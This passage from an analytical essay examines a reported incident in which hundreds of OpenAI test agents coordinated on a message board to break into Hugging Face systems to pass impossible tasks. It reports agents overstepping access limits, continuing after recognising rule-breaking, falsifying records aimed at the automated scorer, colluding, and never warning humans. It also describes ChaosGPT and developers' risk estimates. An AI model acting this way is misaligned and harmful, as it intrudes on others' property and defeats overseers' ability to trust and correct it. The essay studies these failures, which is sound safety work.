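The same analysis classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or earlier records for about 30. OpenAI's report emphasises stealing solutions more. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because an agent could want the records of earlier attempts for either purpose, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail.

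No such scorer existed. OpenAI had not set up a check of the agents' records, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Much of their enormous search went into solving a problem they had only imagined.

None of the motives in the table involves wanting to hurt anyone. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". The agents would presumably have left Hugging Face alone if doing so had earned them a passing score. In that respect they resembled the hunters of Steller's sea cow more than Aum Shinrikyo. They did harm because reaching their goal seemed to require intruding on somebody else's property.

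### Persistence and disregard for limits

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the others. Agents allowed to do more reasoning were also more likely to use the board.

A limited goal can therefore produce unlimited effort if the agent can't reach it. Bostrom's paperclip counter never stopped checking because it lost nothing it cared about by checking again. An agent with an impossible task and days of computing time left is in a similar position. A human tester would eventually have stopped, or at least complained to a colleague about the broken question.

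The agents also continued when they recognised that they were breaking the rules, which allowed them to use only one specified weakness in each target. The chains of thought that Wijk and colleagues published in August show that agents often recognised that what they were doing was unintended, although Fortune had suggested in July that the models may not have considered it cheating. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

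The threat of disqualification mostly changed how the agents cheated and did not persuade them to report that the task was impossible. This is close to Byrnes's example in which a penalty for lying turns into a penalty for being caught. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' records showed clear interest in altering those records, and about 7 per cent falsified some details in small trials. They nearly always had the automated scorer in mind rather than a human reader.

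The agents searched as intensely as an extreme optimiser would, but their goals were less narrow. Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results could help other agents. One agent with a lot of time left agreed to end its run early, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would have left such risks to others, but Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents doing so. Training may explain their cooperation, since OpenAI had rewarded its models for working together in other settings.

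The agents' behaviour had other limits. A leading coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection between the company and the test. An agent that had gained the power to delete or restart some of Hugging Face's machines left them alone on ethical grounds, though it continued the attack in other ways. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to data, and a fellow agent vetoed the message as manipulation. The veto was odd in the middle of a break-in, but people also keep some rules while breaking others.

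Individual agents were often a hot mess. They announced patterns on thin evidence, confused one another's identities and overwrote shared work. That didn't stop the group, because a discovery by one agent was soon available to all. If each of 100 agents independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

Varied, unreliable attempts can even help this kind of search, because a hundred agents that made the same mistake would all fail. The finding that errors become more random on long tasks is therefore less reassuring for groups of agents than for a single agent.

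### The agents that did not join

If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that used the message board were at most 6 per cent of them. Many of the rest had tasks they could solve, and others ran out of time or never found the board, so their absence is not evidence of restraint. The fairest group to examine is the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, because they all had the opportunity to join it. More than 90 per cent of them quickly did.

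Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused outright. It identified what another agent was doing as malicious and decided to avoid it. Nobody knows why it behaved differently from others with much the same training, and its refusal doesn't seem to have influenced them. In Milgram's experiments, people became much more likely to resist when they saw others refuse, but almost all the examples visible to these agents were of agents taking part.

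No agent tried to warn a human. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some agents wrote that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others wrote that they had nobody to tell. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the proper authority.

The risk that a recruit will go to the police helps protect against human conspiracies, but that protection hardly operated here. As evidence, the 700 attackers are closer to one or two independent cases, because nearly all were copies of one model, in similar situations and reading the same messages.

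The investigation has limits. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published, but OpenAI set the period the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigators were to examine only the week of 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the records date from that July week. The investigators had only six days on site, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They also could not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which is the most important question about a possible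 extreme optimiser.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to finish its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator may have been useful ways to do that. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents broke into other machines for the sake of a test score, as Omohundro's chess robot did for the sake of chess.

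### Destructive goals and developers' ratings

An AI system has pursued human extinction as its stated goal, but only because a user told it to. In April 2023, an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT with Auto-GPT, a program that let a language model plan and carry out a series of steps, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity and gaining power over the world. ChaosGPT searched the web for the most powerful nuclear weapons, posted threats on Twitter, and tried to recruit another AI agent, which declined.

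ChaosGPT had an extinction-level goal but almost no ability to advance it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were far more capable, but they did not have such a goal. The ChaosGPT experiment shows that a model may go along with an instruction to pursue human extinction, so someone who wanted to end humanity would not have to wait for an AI to develop that goal on its own. Because a person supplied the goal, perhaps as a joke, the experiment doesn't show what goals AI systems have by default.

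Developers have begun to publish their own estimates of how dangerous their models' unprompted behaviour could be. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic estimated a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. This estimate covers one model, now more than a year old, and comes from the company that sells it.

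OpenAI says the agents in July ran without the protections its customers' models have. In a test it created afterwards, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that a second model, which it uses to review risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs it tested. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI's own experiments.

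Even after a hundredfold reduction, some runs would still go wrong if there were enough of them. These failures might do little harm if they stayed isolated, but the July incident began with one agent posting a request for help, and within three hours 53 agents were using the board.
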